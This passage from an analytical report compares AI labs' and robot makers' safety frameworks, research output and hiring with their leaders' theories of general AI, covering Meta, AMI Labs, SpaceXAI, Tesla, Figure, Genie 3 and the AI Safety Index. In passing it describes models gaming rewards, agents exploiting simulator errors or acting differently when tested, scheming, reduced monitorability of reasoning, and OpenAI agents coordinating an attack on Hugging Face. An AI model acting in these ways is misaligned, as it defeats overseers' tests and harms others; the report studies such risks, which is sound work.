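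The examples of acceptable behaviour look lenient. They include a score of at least 40% on a test called MASK and at most 50% on one called Agent Misalignment. If the second score is the share of trials in which a model misbehaves, a model could misbehave in half of them and still pass.

Meta added physical autonomy to the risks it considers after LeCun had left, though his roadmap makes this kind of risk pressing. Of Meta's additions, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that his theory influenced the company. Meta now worries about AI that directs swarms of drones or runs power grids. It hasn't set a threshold yet, but suggests first testing whether a model can, in a simulation, fly a drone in from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture.

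Meta's approach to safety has also moved away from LeCun's. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company explains that it trained Muse Spark on the reasons behind its safety rules so that the model could handle unforeseen situations. Meta also uses filters outside the model, but much of its approach is the fine-tuning that LeCun rejects. The company found that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. Under the framework, Wang, who was hired to help Meta catch up with competitors, also oversees such safety assessments and can approve a model for release.

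### AMI Labs and its guardrails

LeCun has far more influence at AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. Alexandre LeBrun runs the company, which launched in January 2026 and is based in Paris. AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". It wants to work in industrial process control, robotics and healthcare, among other fields.

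These are sensible places to start. LeCun's argument is strongest in factories, where many of the limits are physical quantities that sensors can measure. Hospitals are harder, because a plan can keep every instrument reading within its limits and still be wrong for the patient.

AMI's description of its technology includes no test that a guardrail has to pass. The company may have such tests in private, and Becher reports that LeBrun estimated the first usable technology would take about a year. The AMI grades below are based on that description and on LeCun's papers and talks, so they are less certain than the Meta grades, which apply to version 2 of Meta's framework.

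| Risk | Meta | AMI Labs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Prepared for | Absent | Meta has thresholds and safeguards; LeCun's design is about accidents |
| Stolen weights | Prepared for | Absent | Meta tightens access to dangerous models |
| Automated AI research | Prepared for | Absent | Meta has tests and plans to track the pace of progress |
| Planning toward a badly specified objective | Named only | Named only | Meta will report cases of models gaming their rewards; AMI has guardrails but no published test |
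| Change after release | Absent | Named only | Meta has no rule for models that learn in use; LeCun would freeze the intrinsic cost to prevent drift |
| Physical harm and hijacked robots | Named only | Named only | Meta is still studying the risk; LeCun suggests costs for excessive force and dangerous tools |

AMI's column closely matches what LeCun's theory predicts. He addresses the risks of planners, learning systems and robots, but offers little on the risks covered in the scaling labs' frameworks. He goes further than Sutskever or Silver by building a safeguard into the system itself, but he treats it as a reason not to worry. In each case, a test of whether the safeguard works is missing.

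The omission of misuse is more serious because AMI plans to release some of its work as open source. The system itself can't change LeCun's guardrails, but anyone with the code and weights could delete one. This would probably be easier than retraining a language model to stop refusing requests, since the guardrail is a separate part with a known location. AMI also intends to sell licensed products, so it could keep its most capable planners closed.

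The same separation would make AMI's safety claims unusually easy to check, because the company could publish its list of guardrails, the weight given to each, and how often its world model fails to predict that an action will break one. Language model companies can't be this exact because their models' safety rules are spread across billions of parameters.

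## Robots and simulated worlds: Tesla, World Labs and the robotics companies

LeCun wants AI to learn about the physical world largely by watching it, while other leaders want AI to practise in a robot's body or in a simulation. Elon Musk runs Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and controls xAI, the lab that makes the chatbot Grok. The lab merged into his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), and is now called SpaceXAI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, co-founded World Labs to build AI that understands three-dimensional space. Brett Adcock founded Figure, which makes humanoid robots for factories and homes.

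If these leaders expect general AI to come from robots, their companies should prepare for robots that injure people or get hijacked. A company that trains robots in simulation should also check that behaviour that looks safe there is safe in a real kitchen.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

A leader can expect robots to sell extremely well without believing that general AI requires them. One way to tell these beliefs apart is to ask whether the leader would still expect general AI if nobody ever built a good robot.

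In January 2022, Musk wrote that Tesla's AI might play a role in general AI because it trains against the outside world, especially with the arrival of Optimus. But in October 2025, he put the chance that Grok 5, his lab's planned language model, would reach general AI at 10% and rising. That forecast makes no sense if he thinks a body is essential, so he seems to see robots as one of several routes to general AI.

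According to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), Adcock is betting that humanoids will follow the same path as language models, with more data and computing power making one robot brain good at almost any physical job. In September 2026 Figure agreed to an initial $3.5 billion computing deal, and Adcock said the company was "largely constrained by data and compute".

The bet has some support. Figure reported that its robots completed 237 of 420 household trials, or about 56%, in 30 homes where they hadn't trained. Nobody outside the company has tested this, and a robot with that success rate is far from a useful housekeeper. If it had five such tasks to do in a morning, and success on each was independent, it would complete all five about 6% of the time. Adcock hopes the robots will be able to do several hours of chores in any home by roughly May 2027, though he says he can't promise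 it.

Musk is sceptical of his competitors' robots. In November he said most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and gave the example of a robot that couldn't find an apple after someone moved the table it was on. Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second video of a Figure robot finding an apple after a person had moved the table. The 420 trials are better evidence than the video, because a company can choose which video to post.

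Li's claim is about understanding space. In her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she describes language models as eloquent but inexperienced, and says they do little better than chance at judging distances or mentally rotating objects. She wants world models that can generate consistent scenes, accept many kinds of input and predict what happens after an action. A system could in principle learn all this without a body, from video and three-dimensional scans.

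The way companies collect data for world models also weakens the argument that AI needs a body. Transformer reports that startups pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking and doing laundry. If that works, AI can learn from footage of people instead of from a body of its own. Language models, which have no bodies, have already produced important results in mathematics.

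Hassabis's definition of general AI requires the ability to control a body. If general AI only has to do most of the mental work that humans do, nobody has shown that it needs a body. Robots may well be an excellent product whether or not general AI needs one.

### How Genie 3 trains an agent

Training robots in the real world is slow, and they can break things while they learn. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) explains that this leaves too little real data to train robots for every situation, which is why researchers want simulators. Engineers usually build a simulator by programming objects and the laws of physics. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, is instead a neural network that learned to generate an environment one frame at a time.

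Training an agent in it would work like this:

1. A researcher describes a world in words, such as a warehouse with a forklift, and Genie 3 generates the first view.
2. The agent gets that view and a goal, such as reaching the forklift, and chooses a movement.
3. Genie 3 generates the next view from the earlier views and the movement, without knowing the goal.
4. The cycle repeats until the agent succeeds or runs out of time. A separate program scores the attempt, and training makes the successful choices more likely.

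The researcher can then describe another warehouse, or a forest, and start again. In *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer call this an "unlimited curriculum" and consider world models a key stepping stone to general AI. Jack Parker-Holder, the project's lead author, hopes for a "Move 37 moment" for agents with bodies, according to TechTalks. Move 37 was a move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that no expert had expected.

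In Go, a surprising strategy is welcome because the computer simulates the rules exactly. Genie 3 only approximates physics, so a surprising strategy may exploit an error in the simulation. Suppose a simulated door sometimes lets an agent through when it approaches from the side. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulation, so the agent may learn to walk into doors from the side, and a robot running that agent would hit a real door.

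Transformer reports that agents can stay in a Genie 3 world for only a few minutes and can do little more complex than walk or jump. World Labs has criticised both Genie 3 and its own Real-Time Frame Model, another interactive video generator, for producing "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

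Errors can also build up, because each frame Genie 3 generates depends on earlier ones, and a three-minute session at 24 frames a second contains 4,320. World Labs' product Marble avoids some of this by building a lasting three-dimensional scene, which keeps its shape when the viewer turns around. But a robot needs more than shape. A full suitcase looks the same as an empty one, and a wet floor can look dry, so a robot trained on appearances may use the wrong force.

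Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues more broadly against relying on substitutes for real-world experience in his essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025). A substitute such as simulation helps only where it resembles the real world closely enough for the lessons to carry over. A more capable model is better at telling the simulator from the real world, so it may learn to behave differently in each. Levine concludes that robots need a lot of real experience, with substitutes as a supplement. His company collects such experience, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The argument also applies to safety tests run in a simulator.

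Even an imperfect simulator is useful for testing how a robot responds to potential accidents. Genie 3 lets a user change the simulated world with a text prompt while an agent is moving through it. A tester could make a simulated child run in front of the robot a thousand times without putting a real child at risk. A robot that ignores the child isn't ready, but stopping is weaker evidence that a robot is safe, because the simulator may be wrong about how far it would slide on a real floor.

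### Force limits and emergency stops

Factories have dealt with dangerous robots for decades, and their approach starts from how much force a human body can take. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes a device that imitates how different parts of the body give way under pressure. Engineers measure the force when a robot hits the device. The work supported ISO 10218, a standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people.

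A simple model treats the body part as a spring. The peak force in a collision is then

F = v × √(μk)

where v is the speed of the impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the person. With μ at 4 kilograms and k at 25,000 newtons per metre, an arm moving at half a metre per second hits with about 158 newtons. At one metre per second it hits with 316. An engineer can therefore choose the largest acceptable force and work back to a speed limit.

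Such a limit protects a bystander equally well whatever made the arm move, whether a software error, a malicious instruction or a hijacker, as long as the limit runs on separate hardware that the AI can't change.

These standards fit humanoid robots poorly. According to Failure-First, a research project on how AI systems fail, ISO 10218 applies only partly to them because its rules suit fixed arms, and the United States has no federal safety tests specifically for humanoids. US employers still have a general duty to keep workplaces safe.

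Emergency stops illustrate the problem. When someone cuts the power, a factory arm can lock its joints and stay in place, but a two-legged robot falls over. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 4.8 metres. To stop safely, the robot would have to kneel or sit first, which requires working motors and software just when something has gone wrong. An ISO committee has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep their balance.

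### What a force limit misses

A household robot could pour bleach into a drinking glass or let a burglar in without exceeding any force limit. AI safety deals with failures like these, whether they come from misuse, misalignment or a misunderstanding. But it also misses some physical hazards, because a robot whose model refuses every harmful request can still swing its arm too fast.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, which turn pictures and spoken instructions into movement, need both physical safeguards and checks on their judgement. Google relies on conventional controllers to limit force and avoid collisions, and uses the ASIMOV benchmark to test the models' judgement.

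Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They used AI to generate undesirable situations from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. A model judges whether an action is acceptable, and the researchers compare its judgments with people's. The hospital reports are a sensible source because they record how people get hurt at home, including ways a programmer might never think of.

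Sermanet and colleagues also tested "constitutions", written rules that the model consults before it decides. AI generated some constitutions from the data and then amended them to handle exceptions. For example, a rule against handing people sharp objects would need an exception for a cook who asks for a knife. With the best generated constitution, the model's verdicts matched people's 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with human-written rules or no rules.

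That leaves about 16 wrong verdicts in every 100. The researchers deliberately chose troubling situations, so a robot would make mistakes less often during ordinary housework, but its judgement matters most in situations like these. ASIMOV tests a model's verdict on an action, not what the robot's arm then does. A robot could correctly judge that it mustn't hit a child and still fail to stop in time, so the benchmark complements a crash test but can't replace one.

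### Musk's theory of truth-seeking AI

Musk has a separate theory about how to make AI safe. When he announced his lab in 2023, he argued that an AI that tries to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. The lab's mission still refers to "maximally truth-seeking" AI.

An AI's curiosity about people would give them too little protection. Scientists find mice interesting and experiment on them. A curious AI might want to keep some people alive, but that doesn't mean it would respect their wishes or leave them in charge. It would also have reason to seek resources that people need, as would an AI with almost any other goal. Truthfulness toward users is more clearly valuable, because people can correct an honest system more easily, but an AI that is very good at discovering the truth can still lie about it.

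If xAI followed Musk's theory, one would expect it to test whether its models break rules or harm people to learn something, and to limit lying strictly. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 did limit lying, but very loosely (xAI, 2025). xAI could release a model that was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Even though the test is meant to provoke lies, that is an odd standard for a company that relies on truth-seeking for safety. The framework mentioned truth-seeking mainly in a line about tools that might help users sort through biased material.

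The framework was more specific about weapons. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This threshold is clear, but a persistent user could still get an answer. If a model answered 4% of such questions and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer.

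A second version followed in December, in which xAI (2025) referred to general standards for managing AI risk and to practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In the version of June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) lists four areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

The company says it took these from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It tests for the first three and describes safeguards against them, but manipulation has no section of its own. The numerical limits on restricted answers and lying are gone. The company still refers to thresholds and risk tiers, so it may still use numerical limits privately, but outsiders can no longer check whether a model meets them.

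Neither the August 2025 nor the June 2026 version of the framework includes robots among the risks. If Musk is right that experience of the physical world helps produce general AI, it is strange that the framework for his main AI models doesn't cover physical accidents, even though Tesla builds Optimus and the lab doesn't. The framework is much closer to other labs' frameworks than to either of Musk's theories.

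They also cover only very severe harms. In 2025 the company concentrated on misuse that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes the global uproar after many people used Grok to digitally undress others. A framework for catastrophes wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, but the episode suggests ordinary safeguards were weak.

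The same article reports a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer at the lab, who alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to its leaders. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored this. The company did not immediately comment. It had promised, in the framework it published weeks before the dismissal, that staff could anonymously report breaches without retaliation. If Kim's account is true, Musk's views had less effect on the lab's safety work than Ba's did.

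Musk has proposed safeguards for Optimus that fit a robot much better. When he announced it in 2021, he said people would be able to outrun it and probably overpower it. In a TED interview the next year, he suggested a chip that would stop the robot whenever anyone told it to, and that nobody could update remotely. Such a chip would be a good defense against hijacking, because an attacker who controlled a fleet over the internet couldn't remove the stop command. However, a robot still has to stop without falling on anyone, and Tesla doesn't appear to have published tests showing that Optimus can.

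### The dispute at Figure

Figure seemed to take physical safety seriously. It announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety to test its robots' stability, navigation and ability to detect people. Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots* names Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Amazon Robotics, as the centre's head. heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reported at the time that humanoids lacked emergency stops and guidelines on collisions.

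Figure fired him in September 2025. He sued on November 21 in federal court in California, alleging that the company had dismissed several of his warnings because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* describes the main allegations. Gruendel says he measured impacts from the Figure 02 robot at twenty times the threshold of pain, and estimated that it could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. The complaint accuses the chief engineer of removing a safety feature because he disliked how it looked, and of gutting a safety plan that Gruendel had shown to investors.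 Gruendel says his weekly safety meetings with Adcock became fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly.

*Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, summarises the complaint. It adds that Figure allegedly had no formal system for recording accidents and near misses, and that Gruendel had urged the company to keep a certified emergency stop. He says Figure told him it was letting him go because of a "change in direction". Under one of the California laws he relies on, a court presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of their complaint about working conditions, but the employer can rebut this.

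Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and that the company would discredit his claims in court. No trial had tested them as of December 2026, according to Modern Robotics. The most important claims should be possible to check against impact measurements, meeting records and the design of a removed part. Building a strong robot isn't negligent in itself, since a machine that lifts heavy boxes could injure someone if its safeguards failed. The court would need to know whether Figure had such safeguards and weakened them.

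SpaceXAI's grades are based on its June 2026 framework. Tesla and Figure don't appear to have published comparable frameworks, so theirs are based on public statements and, for Figure, the announced safety centre.

| Risk | SpaceXAI | Tesla | Figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Prepared for | Absent | Absent | SpaceXAI tests its models and trains them to refuse |
| Harmful manipulation | Named only | Absent | Absent | SpaceXAI lists it without a specific test or safeguard |
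| Stolen weights | Prepared for | Absent | Absent | SpaceXAI encrypts weights, restricts access and has its security evaluated |
| Automated AI research | Absent | Absent | Absent | SpaceXAI proposed tracking AI-written code in 2025 but sets no threshold |
| Misaligned AI | Prepared for | Absent | Absent | SpaceXAI tests for deception and monitors models after release |
| Planning toward a badly specified objective | Absent | Absent | Absent | No company has a test for it |
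| Change after release | Absent | Absent | Absent | SpaceXAI reassesses updated models but has no rule for models that learn in use |
| Physical harm and hijacked robots | Absent | Named only | Named only | Musk proposed a stop chip; Figure planned tests but has published no threshold |

World Labs doesn't appear to have published a safety framework either. Its risks depend on how customers use the worlds it generates. A mistake in a generated world is harmless in a film, but it could lead a robot trained there to injure someone.

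The robot makers' grades may be too low, because engineers often keep impact tests and risk assessments internal. Figure could settle much of the doubt by publishing how hard its current robot can hit a person, which limits prevent that, and what happens when someone presses the emergency stop.

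## What the labs publish and whom they hire

Adding a risk to a safety framework takes less money and staff time than researching it or hiring people to work on it. A lab's research and hiring should therefore show more clearly than its framework which risks it worries about. For example, a lab that expects continual learning to lead to general AI should be publishing research on models that change after release and hiring people to test them.

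### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give the most detailed breakdown by topic in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They searched a large preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for papers published from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked for technical research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to the research area that fitted best.

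They found 80 papers in nine areas, and none in two others that researchers outside the companies were already exploring.

| Research area | Papers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Help people train AI on tasks whose results they struggle to judge |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Translate a model's weights into concepts people can understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep systems reliable in unfamiliar situations and under attack |
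| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources |
| Honest AI | 3 | Make systems report accurately what they believe and why |
| Safety by design | 2 | Find new kinds of AI that are safer from the start |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Build simple misbehaving models in order to study them |
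| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from AI systems that interact |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Five of the nine areas have only 11 papers between them.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counts 80 papers. Some accounts, including a web summary of the paper, give the total as 61, which comes from the first version, where faulty code left some papers on the preprint server out of the count. Delaney and colleagues corrected the error on September 25, 2024. The corrected paper has a small inconsistency, listing 19 interpretability papers but elsewhere giving Anthropic's share as 12 out of 17.

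Because labs don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company gains from each kind of research. The research might improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its product more useful. Work on human feedback does all three, since it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful. Work on model organisms is far less attractive because it could alarm the public, encourage new regulation and, if the company were later sued, help to prove that it had known about a danger.

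Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They seem to have been wrong about model organisms. By spring 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were mentoring outside researchers on the subject, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's regular assessment of AI companies. Staff at the three companies were also mentoring people on how to control untrusted AIs, an area with no papers in 2024.

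Mentoring takes less effort than a research programme, but the roadmaps explain it better than commercial incentives do. A company that plans to hand its research to AI needs to know how a misaligned model would behave and how to get useful work out of a model it doesn't trust.

The lack of papers on multi-agent safety looks more serious now than it did in 2024, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board. But the count somewhat overstates the gap, since the search didn't cover related work that DeepMind had published, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate.

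### Safety's share of published research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition of safety, which includes bias, privacy and reliability. It compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. The researchers collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, using an open research database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used an OpenAI model to help identify the safety papers and sort them into eight categories. For most comparisons they split the credit for joint work, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper.

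By one count, 1,178 of 9,439 papers, or about 12.5%, were safety papers. Only 383 of these came from companies, and the other 795 came from universities.

The paper's breakdown doesn't match its headline total of 9,439. It shows 6,104 generative AI papers from universities and 2,157 from companies, or 8,261 in all. The difference, 1,178, is exactly the number of safety papers, so either the breakdown leaves them out or the headline total counts them twice. If it counts them twice, safety's share is about 14.3%. This doesn't affect the comparison between companies and universities much. After splitting the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

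They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and harms after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers matched. The search misses papers that use different words, but the companies clearly published much more on training and testing models before release. That balance of research is a poor foundation for continual learning, in which models keep changing after release.

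Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk. They argue that the belief directs attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. If the belief matters as much as they think, leaders' ideas about AI do influence what their companies study, but these are ideas about danger rather than about how to reach general AI.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, tries to measure how each lab's priorities have changed recently, which neither of these counts shows. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, then used Gemini Flash, a Google language model, to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded each safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a curve to each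 company's share of safety items over time.

Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as "the safety company" mostly dates from around 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The author has several doubts about this result. A paper in DeepMind's index isn't equivalent to a post on the front page of a company's website, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. Anthropic may also be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams, such as the one behind Claude Code, publish more. The title of "Putting up Bumpers", an alignment essay by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, for example, gives a language model very little information about the essay's content. Anthropic also publishes much of its alignment research on a separate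 site, which the count seems to have missed.

A newer count supports the more favourable explanation. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled a collection of safety research up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The collection includes only work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and leaves out capabilities research and reports on individual models.

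| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found nothing that qualified from xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or the Chinese company Z.ai.

Anthropic published nearly three times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2023, though safety's share of its papers could still have fallen if its other research grew faster. Anthropic leads in safety research, but by less than its reputation suggests. At the pace of early 2026, it would publish about 19 safety papers that year, compared with 17 from Google DeepMind and 12 from OpenAI.

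Google DeepMind's decline from 2023 to 2025 is harder to interpret, because fewer papers could mean either less safety research or more secrecy. Strauss and colleagues noticed a steep drop in all its public research on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, and thought the company might be holding work back from competitors. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also reports that safety researchers there said it was getting harder to obtain resources or permission to publish.

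### Whether the topics match the roadmaps

OpenAI's research topics fit its roadmap well. In a spring 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, it listed teams and projects on interpreting models' written reasoning, testing whether that reasoning is faithful, and automating alignment research. The first two support its plan to monitor models by reading their reasoning, and the third supports its plan for an automated researcher. OpenAI has also released its tests of how easily people or other AIs can monitor a model.

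OpenAI told the institute that it had discovered limited accidental grading of some released models' written reasoning. It corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Google later described the same kind of accident in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI had little to gain commercially from looking for the problem or admitting it, so its decision to do both is good evidence that it takes its own theory seriously.

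Anthropic's roadmap is less closely linked to its work on interpretability. In a 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, and he wanted tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". Short timelines make this urgent, and a company that expects its models to get around ordinary tests has good reason to look inside them. But interpretability would be just as useful for a neural network that learned from video or kept learning after release. Delaney and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's interest had more to do with its values and history than with general corporate incentives. Anthropic's tests for automated research and for scheming, in which a model hides its aims, fit the roadmap more closely, and a reviewer for the index praised both.

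In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its focus from completely reverse-engineering neural networks to methods that work without a full understanding of them. According to the Future of Life Institute, its reasons included rapid AI progress and the field's mixed record. The change fits the company's 2025 safety plan, which calls for safeguards that are ready at short notice, but has no particular connection to the ideas Hassabis thinks are still missing on the path to general AI.

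None of the counts has a category for continual learning or robots, the topics that would best distinguish the roadmaps. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on reducing the risks of systems already in use, so some work on continual learning would have fallen outside their search. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is an example of robot safety research, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the 11 areas. The counts therefore can't show whether the labs neglect these subjects.

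There are some hints that the labs' safety work overlooks continual learning and robots. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned these topics when describing their safety teams to the institute, though the descriptions were incomplete. Google DeepMind has a fund of $5 million to $15 million a year for outside safety research. The five priorities the institute lists for the fund include interpretability and dangerous abilities but not continual learning. The omission is strange because the company's best-known leader thinks general AI may depend on continual learning, and funding outside researchers would be a cheap way to start work on its safety.

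### From Superalignment to preparedness

The influence of OpenAI's roadmap is visible in its hiring earlier than in its framework. In July 2023 the company created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

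OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to have it do alignment research. Pachocki still proposes essentially this. OpenAI adopted the plan when its models could not do anything like a researcher's job, so the plan can't have been a response to what its products could do.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. If he was right, OpenAI's theory determined the team's goal but didn't guarantee it computing power when other teams wanted the same chips.

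Others left OpenAI for different reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, but said a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he left. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for general AI, left that October because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. His reason suggests that some of what OpenAI's staff knew about safety never reached the public, so publication counts may understate the company's safety work.

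In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. When he announced the vacancy, Altman mentioned hacking, biological abilities, mental health and the safety of running systems that can improve themselves. Almost any large AI company might have chosen the first two, and the third was a response to problems users were already having. Self-improvement fits OpenAI's roadmap best, and the company included it nine months before it announced its automated research intern.

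It is much harder to tell how many people work on each risk. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff were on their safety teams, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave no numbers. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including preparedness and dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic named groups for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and attacks on its own models. Meta named one team for preparedness, attack testing and alignment, and another for security. Z.ai reported more than ten people at a safety centre that works on immediate problems such as jailbreaks.

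A list of teams can mislead without headcounts, because a team might have three people or a hundred. Companies also reorganise often. OpenAI's list included Preparedness in spring, months before the disputed report that the company had disbanded that team. Disbanding a team might end its work or spread it more widely through the company, and finding out which would require tracking the people and their computing budgets.

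Public complaints from former staff aren't a fair way to compare companies, because some people are freer to speak than others. Safety staff who leave quietly may have been treated well, or they may be legally constrained from speaking. The index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can stop former employees from criticising the company. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. Figure's former head of safety made his allegations public by suing.

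### The AI Safety Index

The institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare the labs. The latest edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

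| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.

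All nine companies make large language models, yet their scores range from 2.66 to 0.33. A company's roadmap may influence which risks it works on, but it doesn't determine how much work it does on them. The leaders' attitude to danger seems to predict that better. Amodei founded Anthropic because he was worried about AI, whereas the reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks.

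The index can't test the more unusual roadmaps, because the institute mainly selects companies with highly capable models already in use, which leaves out SSI, Ineffable, AMI Labs, World Labs, Tesla and Figure. The index also has no indicator for continual learning or physical accidents, so a lab could get a good grade without preparing for either.

Some of the findings do bear on the scaling labs' roadmaps. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. This is a serious weakness in a lab that plans to automate its research. That testing took place before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has tightened its internal controls since then.

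The reviewers also found that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm. Every scaling lab claims to prepare for misuse, and such trials are among the most direct ways to measure that risk. But they are slow, as Anthropic found with biological weapons.

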